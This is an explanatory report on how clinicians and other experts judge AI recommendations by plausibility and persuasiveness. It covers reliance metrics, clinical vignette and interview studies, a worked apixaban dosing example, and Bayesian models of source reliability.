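# How experts judge machine recommendations by plausibility and persuasiveness

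## What plausible, persuasive and accurate mean, and how reliance is measured

Doctors, lawyers, air traffic controllers and scientists now work with computer systems that recommend answers, such as a diagnosis, a drug dose, a precedent or a change of heading. They can accept, change or reject a recommendation, but they usually have to decide before anyone can know whether it was right. A biopsy result takes days, and an appeal can take a year. So experts (people with training and practice in the task, whatever they know about AI) instead judge whether the recommendation fits the case and whether the reasons given for it are convincing.

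*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to the computer decision aids of the 1980s. Early studies found that people followed the advice of these aids even when it was clearly incorrect. Researchers came to call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Accidents in the same period drew attention to the opposite problem of operators disregarding information from control systems when they should have used it.

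Researchers still disagree about how useful an expert's impression of a recommendation is. Some consider it a useful filter, built up over years of cases. Others point out that it can let through a well-presented wrong answer or reject good advice that looks odd, and some would rather put the effort into checking accuracy directly. Much of the dispute is about two questions that experiments can test: whether expertise protects people against wrong advice, and whether the reasons a machine shows help them tell right advice from wrong.

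### One dose, four patients

Doctors prescribe apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The standard dose is 5 mg twice a day. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* lists the approved criteria for reducing it. A patient should get 2.5 mg twice a day only if at least two of three things are true: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, and their serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is 1.5 mg/dL or more. Suppose a machine recommends the reduced dose for each of four invented patients.

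| Patient | Criteria met | How 2.5 mg looks | What the criteria require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 84, 52 kg, creatinine 1.1 | Two | Plausible | 2.5 mg, so the recommendation is right |
| Woman of 91, 63 kg, creatinine 1.4 | One | Plausible | 5 mg, so the recommendation is wrong |
| Man of 58 who cycled to the clinic, 59 kg, creatinine 1.6 | Two | Implausible | 2.5 mg, so the recommendation is right |
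| Man of 55, 90 kg, creatinine 0.9 | None | Implausible | 5 mg, so the recommendation is wrong |

A doctor can easily judge the recommendations for the woman of 84 and the man of 55, because plausibility and accuracy agree in both cases. The woman of 91 is the dangerous case. She is frail, and her weight and creatinine both narrowly miss the cut-offs, so a smaller dose feels prudent. Prescribers make this mistake even when no machine recommends the smaller dose. Among 593 patients aged 80 or over who met only the age criterion, 58.3% were on the reduced dose, according to *Clinical characteristics of apixaban prescription in AF patients with single dose-reduction criterion*. *Guideline-discordant dosing of direct-acting oral anticoagulants in the veterans health administration* studied patients in the care system for US veterans who also met only the age criterion. Those over 90 had 3.4 times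 the odds of a wrongly reduced dose compared with those aged 80 to 84, and a creatinine between 1.30 and 1.49, just below the cut-off, multiplied the odds by 5.4 compared with a value below 1. Some of these doctors may have lowered the dose deliberately because they worried about bleeding, though guidelines advise against doing so for that reason alone. Earlier research linked reducing the apixaban dose in patients who don't meet the criteria with up to five times the stroke risk.

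The cyclist's case can lead to the opposite error, because a doctor who associates the reduced dose with frail, elderly people will be inclined to overrule a recommendation that the criteria support.

Plausibility is how well a recommendation fits what the expert already knows and sees in the case, so it depends on the expert as much as on the recommendation. A pharmacist who knows the three cut-offs by heart would find 2.5 mg implausible for the woman of 91 at first glance, while a junior doctor would find it sensible. Accuracy is whether the recommendation is right by a standard independent of how it looks to the expert, in this case the approved dosing criteria, though experts can also dispute what the right answer is.

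Persuasiveness is how strongly the presentation and the reasons move the expert towards accepting a recommendation, whether or not it is right. Suppose the machine tells the doctor that the 91-year-old woman's advanced age, low weight and reduced kidney function favour a lower dose to limit bleeding. The dose is still wrong, but more doctors would probably accept it. The added sentence is an explanation, meaning whatever the machine shows as grounds for its recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the machine actually reached its output, but an explanation need not be faithful. A different explanation might print the patient's three values next to the three cut-offs. That display would persuade the doctor in the case of the 84-year-old woman, but it would reveal the error in the case of the 91-year-old because it lets the doctor check.

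Checking means testing a recommendation against something other than its appearance, such as a source, a measurement, a proof or an outcome. In ordinary use, chatbot answers invoke authority far more often than they provide a means of checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which someone replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. The conversations came from general users, not identified experts. Based on word patterns, 31.9% of the chatbot answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. The paper also counted replies such as "Are you sure?" as checking. This report uses a stricter definition, because a person who asks the same machine to confirm its own claim has not consulted a new source.

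### Trust, reliance and the two error rates

A doctor's trust in a machine is an attitude, the willingness to depend on it under uncertainty, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its recommendations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do.

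The two are loosely related. In a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system (a rule-based advice program) helped people judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed it and found a correlation of 0.425, which leaves over 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Measuring whether experts follow good advice and reject bad advice therefore requires comparing their decisions with the right answers, case by case.

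The simplest way to measure reliance is with two error rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that people reject. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. A doctor who considered each of the four apixaban patients but judged only by plausibility would accept the dose for both women and reject it for both men. Both her error rates would be 50%, the same as she would get on average by flipping a coin.

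Both rates have a blind spot. When a doctor accepts a right recommendation, she may have recognised its quality, or she may have had the same dose in mind already. To separate these, the researcher needs her answer before the advice as well as after it. In Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, 20 used such a stepwise procedure. With three answers, each right or wrong, eight outcomes are possible:

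| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Under the two error rates | Under the before-and-after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice accepted | Moved to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Failed to move |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Gave way |
| Right | Right | Right | Right advice accepted | Left out |
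| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues built their two measures from the first four rows. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong moves to right advice:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer wrong and advice right)

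Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right resists wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer right and advice wrong)

They leave out the other four rows because a person who already agreed with the machine gives no sign of having relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. The choice also matters ethically, because the over-reliance rate does not distinguish a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis on the machine's advice from one who would have missed it anyway.

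The two measures need to be read together, because someone who never changes an answer scores 100% for resisting wrong advice and 0% for moving to right advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 lay participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with advice from a conventional text classifier. Those who saw the advice without any explanation moved to right advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. Experts can be much less willing to change their answers. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, with AI advice whose correctness the researchers controlled. The dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%), which by itself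 would suggest that they could tell right advice from wrong, but they moved to right advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%).

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other measures, including the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the machine's. Both measure movement towards the machine's answer, but not whether that movement was justified. The stepwise procedure may also affect what it measures, since a doctor who has already committed to an answer could be harder to sway than one who sees the recommendation first. Most of this work also concerns lay people. Raees and Papangelis report that the participants in 20 of their 22 studies were lay users or crowd workers, many of them doing tasks unrelated to anything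 they knew about.

### Nurses and physicians who distrusted wrong advice and took it

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and reliance in clinicians. They recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid survey panel in August and September 2025. Each participant read 21 vignettes, short descriptions of fictional patients with common adult complaints, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Each of the two sets of vignettes had ten correct recommendations and eleven deliberately wrong ones. One physician reviewed the material and decided the reference diagnoses.

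For each vignette, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and, on the same screen, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The mean of the three ratings was the trust score. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after submitting their answers. They gained ten points for accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost ten otherwise. In both sets, the first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong.

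Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). Each wrong recommendation was accepted by some participants. Yet participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by 0.77 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), after adjustment for the position and perceived difficulty of the vignette and for differences between participants. In one set, the first wrong recommendation came in the fifth vignette. Mean trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth vignette to 3.56 on the fifth, below the midpoint of the scale, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation.

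On average, these clinicians sensed a problem before anyone told them the answer. It is less clear whether those who had doubts were the same people who then accepted the recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues did not test how each participant's trust affected their decision, and they caution against reading the averages as proof that people recognised an error and accepted it anyway. In an exploratory analysis, the trust gap was wider among participants who had more than ten years of experience or were more self-confident, and narrower on cases that participants found hard. Because the study had 68 participants, the researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses.

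The study has other weaknesses, some serious for the question of expert judgement. Participants reported their own profession, and nobody verified their licences. Nurses do not ordinarily make primary care diagnoses on their own, so most of the sample had clinical training but were not experts in this task. The order of right and wrong recommendations was fixed, so part of the trust gap may come from the particular cases. In one of the two sets, the page moved on after 45 seconds, and the researchers counted the 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Without those 50, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (51.7%) and rejected 86 of 654 right ones (13.1%), so the headline figures somewhat overstate how readily they rejected good advice.

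Two gaps in the design limit what the results can show about plausibility. No one asked participants how plausible a recommendation looked. The researchers reasonably infer from the trust scores that participants were sensitive to apparent plausibility, but trust, transparency and willingness to act are different from fit with the case. Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the machine's, so the data can't show how often the advice changed a mind. In addition, the machine was right only 48% of the time, and participants found this out as they went along.

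### When judging beats accepting everything

The figures from here on are calculated from the counts that Choudhury and colleagues published, and are not findings they report. Participants rejected 374 wrong recommendations and accepted 568 right ones, so 942 of their 1,428 decisions, or 66%, were correct. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 48%, and rejecting every one 52%. Despite their errors, the clinicians did clearly better on this test by using their judgement than they would have done by following either rule.

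If the machine is right 90% of the time and the clinicians' two error rates stay the same, then out of 100 recommendations they reject about 15 of the 90 right ones and catch five of the ten wrong ones. That gives 80 fitting decisions, compared with 90 if they had accepted everything. Their judgement added 18 points over blind acceptance in the earlier case, but here it lowers the total by ten.

The general condition is short. Write p for the machine's accuracy, o for the over-reliance rate and u for the under-reliance rate. A person who judges each recommendation makes a fitting decision in a share p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o) of cases, and a person who accepts everything does so in a share p. Judging comes out ahead only if

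(1 − p)(1 − o) > p × u

that is, if the wrong recommendations caught outnumber the right ones thrown away. Solved for p, the condition is p < (1 − o) ÷ (1 − o + u). With o at 50% and u at 16.5%, the break-even point is a machine accuracy of about 75%. If one drops the 50 missing answers it rises to about 79%.

As machines improve, the under-reliance rate comes to matter more than the over-reliance rate, because there are more right recommendations to reject. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, an expert who caught every wrong recommendation would still do worse than blind acceptance if she rejected more than one right recommendation in nine. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider a machine that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases.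 Depending on which third they reject, their joint accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, while people who always follow the machine match its accuracy. Judging case by case can help only if the errors have a pattern that a person could detect. Schemmer and colleagues note that where errors are random, the best policy is to accept every recommendation from a machine that is more accurate than the person on average and none from one that is less accurate.

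The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If accepting a wrong recommendation did three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the clinicians' judgement would roughly break even at 90% accuracy.

It also assumes that the two error rates would stay the same, but they might not, because people adjust to the machine they have. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kahr and co-workers in which participants trusted and followed advice more when it came from a more accurate model. Clinicians who saw nine in ten recommendations confirmed would presumably reject fewer right ones but accept more wrong ones, and the net effect is hard to predict. If over-reliance rose to 70%, under-reliance would have to fall below 3.3% for judging each recommendation to give better results than accepting them all at 90% accuracy. The errors would also be different.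 Researchers wrote the wrong recommendations in this study on purpose, whereas a very accurate machine's remaining mistakes might cluster in hard cases, where they look most like right answers. They might equally include strange mistakes that any nurse would spot. The 75% figure is best read as a warning about how quickly the balance can tip, not as a threshold for a real clinic.

The 66% is also generous because it counts every rejection of a wrong recommendation as a success, although rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not supply the right one. The clinicians in the experiment did not have to say what the patient had after rejecting a recommendation. If each case has only one right answer, and the clinicians would have found it after half of their rejections of wrong recommendations, they would have ended up right in 53% of cases, and the break-even accuracy would fall from 75% to about 60%.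 The size of this correction depends on the task. A doctor who refuses 2.5 mg for the woman of 91 has only one other approved dose to choose from, but a doctor who rejects the machine's diagnosis for a patient with a fever and a rash may have a dozen others to consider.

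## How experts size up a recommendation at work

Clinicians tend to describe a similar sequence for how they use, or would use, a machine's recommendation. They form an impression of the case, compare the recommendation with it, look into the reasons behind the recommendation if the two differ, and then accept, adapt or reject it. This sequence combines findings from several studies, all in medicine, none of which recorded every step.

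### From first impression to decision

The early steps are clearest in a study at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Wu, Vera and colleagues asked 16 staff in 2025 to think aloud while trying out a decision aid, then interviewed them. The staff included four physicians, two nurse practitioners, three pharmacists, social workers and other support staff. The aid was a mock-up that showed three hypothetical patients, each with a risk of viral failure (treatment no longer controlling the virus) and the factors behind it.

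Participants looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, because they already use those numbers to assess their patients. They also considered housing, insurance and family support, which affect whether a patient keeps taking the medicine. One participant saw no need for a risk score because the viral load was enough to judge the risk.

Whether participants wanted the machine's reasons depended partly on how its rating compared with their own judgment. One would click for an explanation if the aid rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably not if the two matched. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern but illustrate it with only that participant. Others could use the reasons even when they agreed with the aid. For example, if homelessness accounted for part of a patient's risk, a social worker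 could try to find housing.

Opening explanations only after a disagreement saves time, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the expert and the machine both make. In the apixaban example, the doctor's impression and the machine's recommendation both favour the smaller dose for the 91-year-old woman. Because they agree, a doctor with this habit would not open the display that compares her three values with the three cut-offs, and so would not see the error.

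How much this matters depends on whether the doctor and the machine tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose there are two options, and the doctor picks the right one 80% of the time and the machine 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 74% of cases, and about 3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the machine is wrong only when the doctor is also wrong, they agree in 90% of cases, and about 11% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

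Intensive care staff in Australia described a similar habit. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in 2024 about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They concluded that senior clinicians would use such a tool mainly to confirm their own view, and would read its explanations when the output was unexpected or offered something new. Junior clinicians might read the explanations more often because they are still learning.

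Seven of the 14 participants valued explanations that matched their own view of the case. A neonatal doctor with more than 20 years of experience preferred one explanation because it fitted "my ground truth". The doctor seems to have meant their own reading of the patient, rather than the term's machine learning sense of the answer researchers treat as correct when they test a model. If so, the doctor was judging the explanation by its plausibility.

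Four participants said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge a clinician's view, and one senior doctor said that it would make them rethink. Rethinking is useful if the explanation reveals something the doctor missed, but harmful if it leads the doctor to abandon a correct judgement. The study couldn't distinguish the two because it showed only correct predictions.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations for the same alert, produced by different methods. For one patient, the first list of contributing factors began with the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and the second omitted it. Participants didn't much mind such differences as long as the prediction was accurate. That is reasonable when the alert is already known to be right, but a clinician responding to an alert on a ward doesn't yet know whether it is.

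Emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta put more emphasis on verification. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians and interviewed 11 in early 2025. One emergency physician described the approach as "trust, but verify" and wanted the output to make logical sense and have robust data behind it. Only the demand for data goes beyond plausibility. When the interviewees compared mock alerts, seven of the 11 preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study, which a doctor could at least check.

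Fewer of the survey respondents said they would trust AI for sicker patients. Three quarters said they would trust it for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues attribute this to a belief that decisions about sicker patients need more human judgement. Yet when five physicians and advanced practice providers worked through a case of septic shock, they were sceptical about using AI for the routine first steps and more open to it for complex decisions later. Five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but the two findings may be compatible. Clinicians may most want a suggestion when they have the least firm impression of their own to compare it with.

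### Adapting a recommendation, or ignoring it

Experts sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. In a 2023 study led by Venkatesh Sivaraman, intensive care clinicians received treatment recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some adopted only parts of a recommendation. Later work by the same group calls this "negotiation". Sepsis treatment has several components, including intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so a doctor might follow the advice on fluids but withhold the vasopressor. The two error rates can't capture that decision unless the researcher scores each component separately.

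Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) found that some radiologists questioned an AI system's results while others ignored them. The data can't always show whether a radiologist ignored a result or judged it implausible, because one who never reads the output gets the same scores as one who reads each result and always prefers her own answer.

### When the machine's output comes first

A clinician may see an alert before she has any impression of the case, and then examine the patient before making a judgement. One senior nurse in the Australian study said she would probably always take an alert seriously, even if its explanation was poor, and then work out what was happening to the patient. Twelve of the 14 participants said the tool's explanations should prompt a review of the patient or that clinicians should weigh them against the wider circumstances.

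In hard cases there may be no fixed order. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 intensive care fellows, doctors who had finished residency and were starting to make decisions independently, to plan treatment for four real patients with complex sepsis. Each fellow had one case without AI and three with it, each with a different display. Some displays recommended a treatment, and others showed the patient's unusual features, the estimated risk or what doctors had done for similar patients. One model, trained on the records of thousands of earlier intensive care patients, supplied the information for every display.

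The fellows could consult the output at any point, and they did not reason in a fixed order. They used the displays to resolve contradictions, consider alternatives and form a preference for a plan, so some saw the machine's output while still forming their own view. Any later agreement between the output and their view would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate judgements, because the output might have helped to produce the view. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, so routine decisions may well be more orderly.

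A study's design can also lead experts to form their own impression before they consider a recommendation. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model that recommends one of four treatments from patients' questionnaire answers. The psychologists formed their own impressions first partly because the interview guide asked for their assessment of each patient before the model's prediction.

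Kelly and colleagues describe trust as growing in stages. The psychologists saw a possible use for the model, tried to understand its reasoning, compared its output with their own judgement, and decided to rely on it only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview. These stages describe how someone gets to know a system over time, and a psychologist who has reached the last one may assess a single recommendation much faster.

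Plausibility and accuracy are also hard to tell apart in the Danish model. Its developers trained and tested it on treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen for past patients. A recommendation that looks right to those psychologists is therefore likely to count as accurate, whether or not the treatment helps the patient.

### How a cue can help or mislead

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, offer a theory of when such impressions are accurate. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. People cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, much as they might infer that a talkative person in colourful clothes is extraverted. The model builds on two older psychological theories of such judgements, Brunswik's lens model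 and Funder's realistic accuracy model.

A cue has to meet four conditions to help:

- **Relevance:** the cue really does go together with the quality in question.
- **Availability:** the system gives the person access to the cue.
- **Detection:** the person notices it.
- **Utilisation:** the person interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

The first two depend on the system and the last two on the person. Schlicker and colleagues developed the model for judging systems, but they treat perceived trustworthiness as specific to a task, a context and a moment. It is therefore reasonable to extend the model to single recommendations, with plausibility and persuasiveness as two of the cues. The apixaban patients show how each can succeed or fail.

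Plausibility is relevant to the extent that plausible recommendations are right more often than implausible ones. It was no better than chance for the doctor judging the four apixaban doses, but it would be an almost perfect guide for a pharmacist who knows the cut-offs. Its relevance therefore depends on what the expert knows as well as on the machine, which doesn't fit neatly with the model's division between system and person.

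Doctors can judge whether a recommendation is plausible only if they have enough information to compare it with the case. The mock-up in the HIV clinic numbered patients' visits instead of dating them, and one participant didn't know how to read the timeline. Another wanted to know when the clinic had recorded a patient's drug use. Without the dates, they could not easily tell whether a prediction fitted the patient's present situation.

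Detection can fail even when all the information is on the screen. A doctor may read the 91-year-old woman's weight of 63 kg as "light" and not notice that it is above the 60 kg cut-off. In the cyclist's case, the problem is utilisation. The doctor notices that the reduced dose seems wrong for him, and the sensible response is to look up the criteria. If she overrules the machine on the spot, she relies too much on the cue.

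How well persuasiveness indicates a correct recommendation depends on how the machine produces its reasons. If it can write equally convincing paragraphs for 2.5 mg and 5 mg, a convincing paragraph is no evidence that the dose is right. The display of values beside cut-offs is better evidence, because it convinces a careful reader only when the dose is right. Doctors seldom lack reasons when a chatbot offers them unprompted, but a doctor who does not open the explanation will not see them.

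Detection works differently for persuasiveness, because a persuasive text can influence a doctor without her noticing. To treat persuasiveness as a cue, she would have to recognise that the wording, and not a fact about the patient, had swayed her. Correct utilisation might then mean giving the text no weight. This makes persuasiveness the riskier of the two cues. A developer can make an explanation more convincing without making the recommendation more accurate, whereas a plausible recommendation must at least fit some of what the expert knows about the patient.

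Schlicker and colleagues add a second level to the model, on which one person's assessment becomes a cue for others, as with certificates and colleagues' opinions. A senior doctor in the Australian study wanted clinicians with expertise in deteriorating patients to endorse the algorithm. Their endorsement would be very useful if they had compared its alerts with what happened to patients. If they had only found the alerts plausible, their colleagues would be relying on that same impression, though it would look like independent support.

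### Physicians' ratings and benchmark scores

The interviews and observations cannot show whether the recommendations clinicians accepted were right. In the HIV study, the risk levels were illustrations and no model was running. The Atlanta study used mock alerts and hypothetical scenarios, and its researchers say it measured perceived acceptability. The sepsis cases had no agreed best treatment, so the fellows' plans could not be marked right or wrong. People's accounts of their own caution are also a poor guide to what they do. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

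Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, addressed accuracy more directly by comparing physicians' ratings with an outside score. They had six language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B) work through nine clinical cases. Each model questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis, its reasoning and the principles of treatment. Three physicians with different levels of expertise did the same for each case, and the researchers put all the answers into a uniform style. Another 37 physicians then ranked the nine analyses of each case they reviewed and scored them on seven qualities. Overall, they placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 slightly above the senior specialists.

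Eleven physicians helped define the seven qualities in earlier interviews, where they described a correct diagnosis as decisive. One said that clear questioning was no help if the diagnosis was wrong. The rankings only partly support this. In a statistical model relating the scores to the rankings, clinical acceptability had the largest weight, at 0.58. It covers whether a physician could act on the analysis in practice, including whether it is feasible and takes account of risks. The logic of the questioning came next at 0.44, followed by diagnostic accuracy at 0.36. The last two are too close to rank firmly, given standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08, and several of the qualities overlap.

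The physicians also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case. It was lowest for a rare disease affecting several organs and for a common heart condition, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the differences.

Xu and colleagues compared physicians' ratings of models with the models' scores on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark based on real clinical cases that measures how often a model's first answer is the correct diagnosis. Models with higher scores generally received higher ratings, but the ratings rose less steeply among the top-scoring models. The exact shape of that curve is uncertain because the comparison included only six models. If the flattening is real, physicians' ratings are less useful for telling a very good model from a slightly better one.

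To see which qualities the two measures weighted differently, the researchers shuffled the models' scores on one quality at a time, 10,000 times each, and recalculated the ranking. They counted how often the new ranking moved close to the benchmark's. This happened 8,065 times when they shuffled clinical acceptability, 7,143 times for the logic of the questioning, and 147 times for diagnostic accuracy. They concluded that the benchmark gives little weight to the first two qualities, which matter to physicians.

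A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would miss some mistakes that affect patients' safety. For example, one physician noticed that a model had suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose weakened heart could not pump the extra fluid.

However, the physicians could see the reference diagnosis and treatment while they scored, so their ratings show what they value in an analysis when they can compare it with the answer, not just how plausible they found it. In one rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct diagnosis, which most of the other analysts missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the conclusion. A doctor reading that analysis on a ward, without the reference answer, would have had good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

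## The case for trusting an expert's sense of what is plausible

A doctor can reasonably doubt a recommendation that doesn't fit the patient, even if she turns out to be wrong. She has examined him and treated others like him, so her beliefs are evidence about the right answer. She also has few other ways to check the recommendation at that moment. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) points out that users can't run the tests that a system's designers can. People who defend the expert's judgement conclude that when a recommendation clashes with what she knows, it is more likely to be wrong, and the machine behind it is more likely to be unreliable.

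The reasoning is much older than computers. The philosopher David Hume asked in an eighteenth-century letter whether a sensible man would investigate every silly tale of witches. McGrew (2012), in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, quotes the letter and accepts that a story's improbability can reasonably affect how reliable we think its teller is.

### A source that either knows or guesses

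The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann expressed this reasoning as a probability model in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. They had already applied the same idea to scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In the model, someone hears a source assert a claim without knowing whether the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts claims at random, regardless of whether they are true.

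The model needs three probabilities:

- *r* is the listener's initial probability that the source is reliable.
- *h* is the listener's initial probability that the claim is true.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would assert this claim.

There are only two ways for the source to assert the claim. It may be reliable and the claim true, which has probability *rh*, or it may be unreliable and happen to assert the claim, which has probability (1 − *r*)*a*. The probability that the source is reliable, given that it has asserted the claim, is the first possibility's share of the total:

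R = rh ÷ (rh + (1 − r)a)

If the source is reliable, the claim is certainly true, and if it is unreliable, its assertion carries no information and leaves the probability at *h*. The overall probability that the claim is true is therefore R + (1 − R)*h*.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a machine recommending apixaban doses is reliable. There are two approved doses, so an unreliable machine would recommend the reduced one about half the time, and *a* is 0.5. Overall she expects the machine to be right 85% of the time, because it is always right if reliable and right half the time if not. How she should respond to a recommendation of 2.5 mg depends on how likely she thought that dose was to be right beforehand:

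| Probability that 2.5 mg is right, before the recommendation | Probability that the machine is reliable, afterwards | Probability that 2.5 mg is right, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The bottom row could describe the 58-year-old cyclist, for whom the reduced dose looks absurd. The doctor's confidence in the machine should fall from 0.70 to 0.32, but her confidence in the dose should rise from 0.10 to 0.39. The model therefore gives no reason to dismiss an implausible recommendation outright. A 39% chance that the dose is right is easily enough to justify looking up the criteria.

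If she had no way of looking them up, she should still prescribe 5 mg, which remains the more likely answer at 61%. With two options and a machine that is equally likely to err in either direction, she should overrule it only if her initial confidence in the other option is higher than the machine's accuracy. Here she would have to be more than 85% sure, or more than 95% sure if the machine were right 95% of the time.

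The model is a simplification, since no real machine is either always right or answers purely at random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) defend it in *Formal models of source reliability* as a minimal model for someone who knows almost nothing about how a source produces its answers. Intermediate values of *r* can then represent a partly reliable source.

The model also assumes that the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are initially independent. This assumption fails if, for example, a diagnostic system is known to do badly on rare diseases, because its reliability then depends on whether the patient has one.

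### Rare is not the same as implausible

The formula lowers the source's reliability only when *h* is smaller than *a*, meaning that the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source would be to make it. With two possible doses, a recommendation counts against the source if the doctor thought that dose was less than 50% likely to be right. With many possible answers, the threshold is much lower.

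McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a fair lottery. A report that a particular ticket won is very improbable beforehand, but only because it is so specific, so it doesn't make the witness less credible. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each of 1,000 tickets has a 0.001 chance of winning, and a witness who picked a number at random would also name the winning ticket with probability 0.001. The report therefore leaves the probability that the witness is reliable at 0.70, but raises the probability that the ticket won from 0.001 to about 0.70.

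A diagnosis often has many possible answers, unlike a choice between two doses. Suppose a machine chooses among 50 diseases and names one that the doctor considered 2% likely. If an unreliable machine would pick evenly among the 50, this answer gives the doctor no reason to trust the machine less. But if she knows that the machine, when unreliable, would name this disease 30% of the time, the probability that it is reliable drops from 0.70 to about 0.13. Her knowledge of the disease is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what she knows about the machine's errors. Experts in medicine or law may know little about those errors.

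### When a second source agrees

A machine can regain lost credibility when a second source agrees with it. If another machine, independent of the first and with the same initial reliability, also recommends the reduced dose for the cyclist, the probability that the first machine is reliable rises from 0.32 to 0.64, and the probability that the dose is right becomes 0.78. If a third such machine agreed, these probabilities would rise to 0.78 and 0.95.

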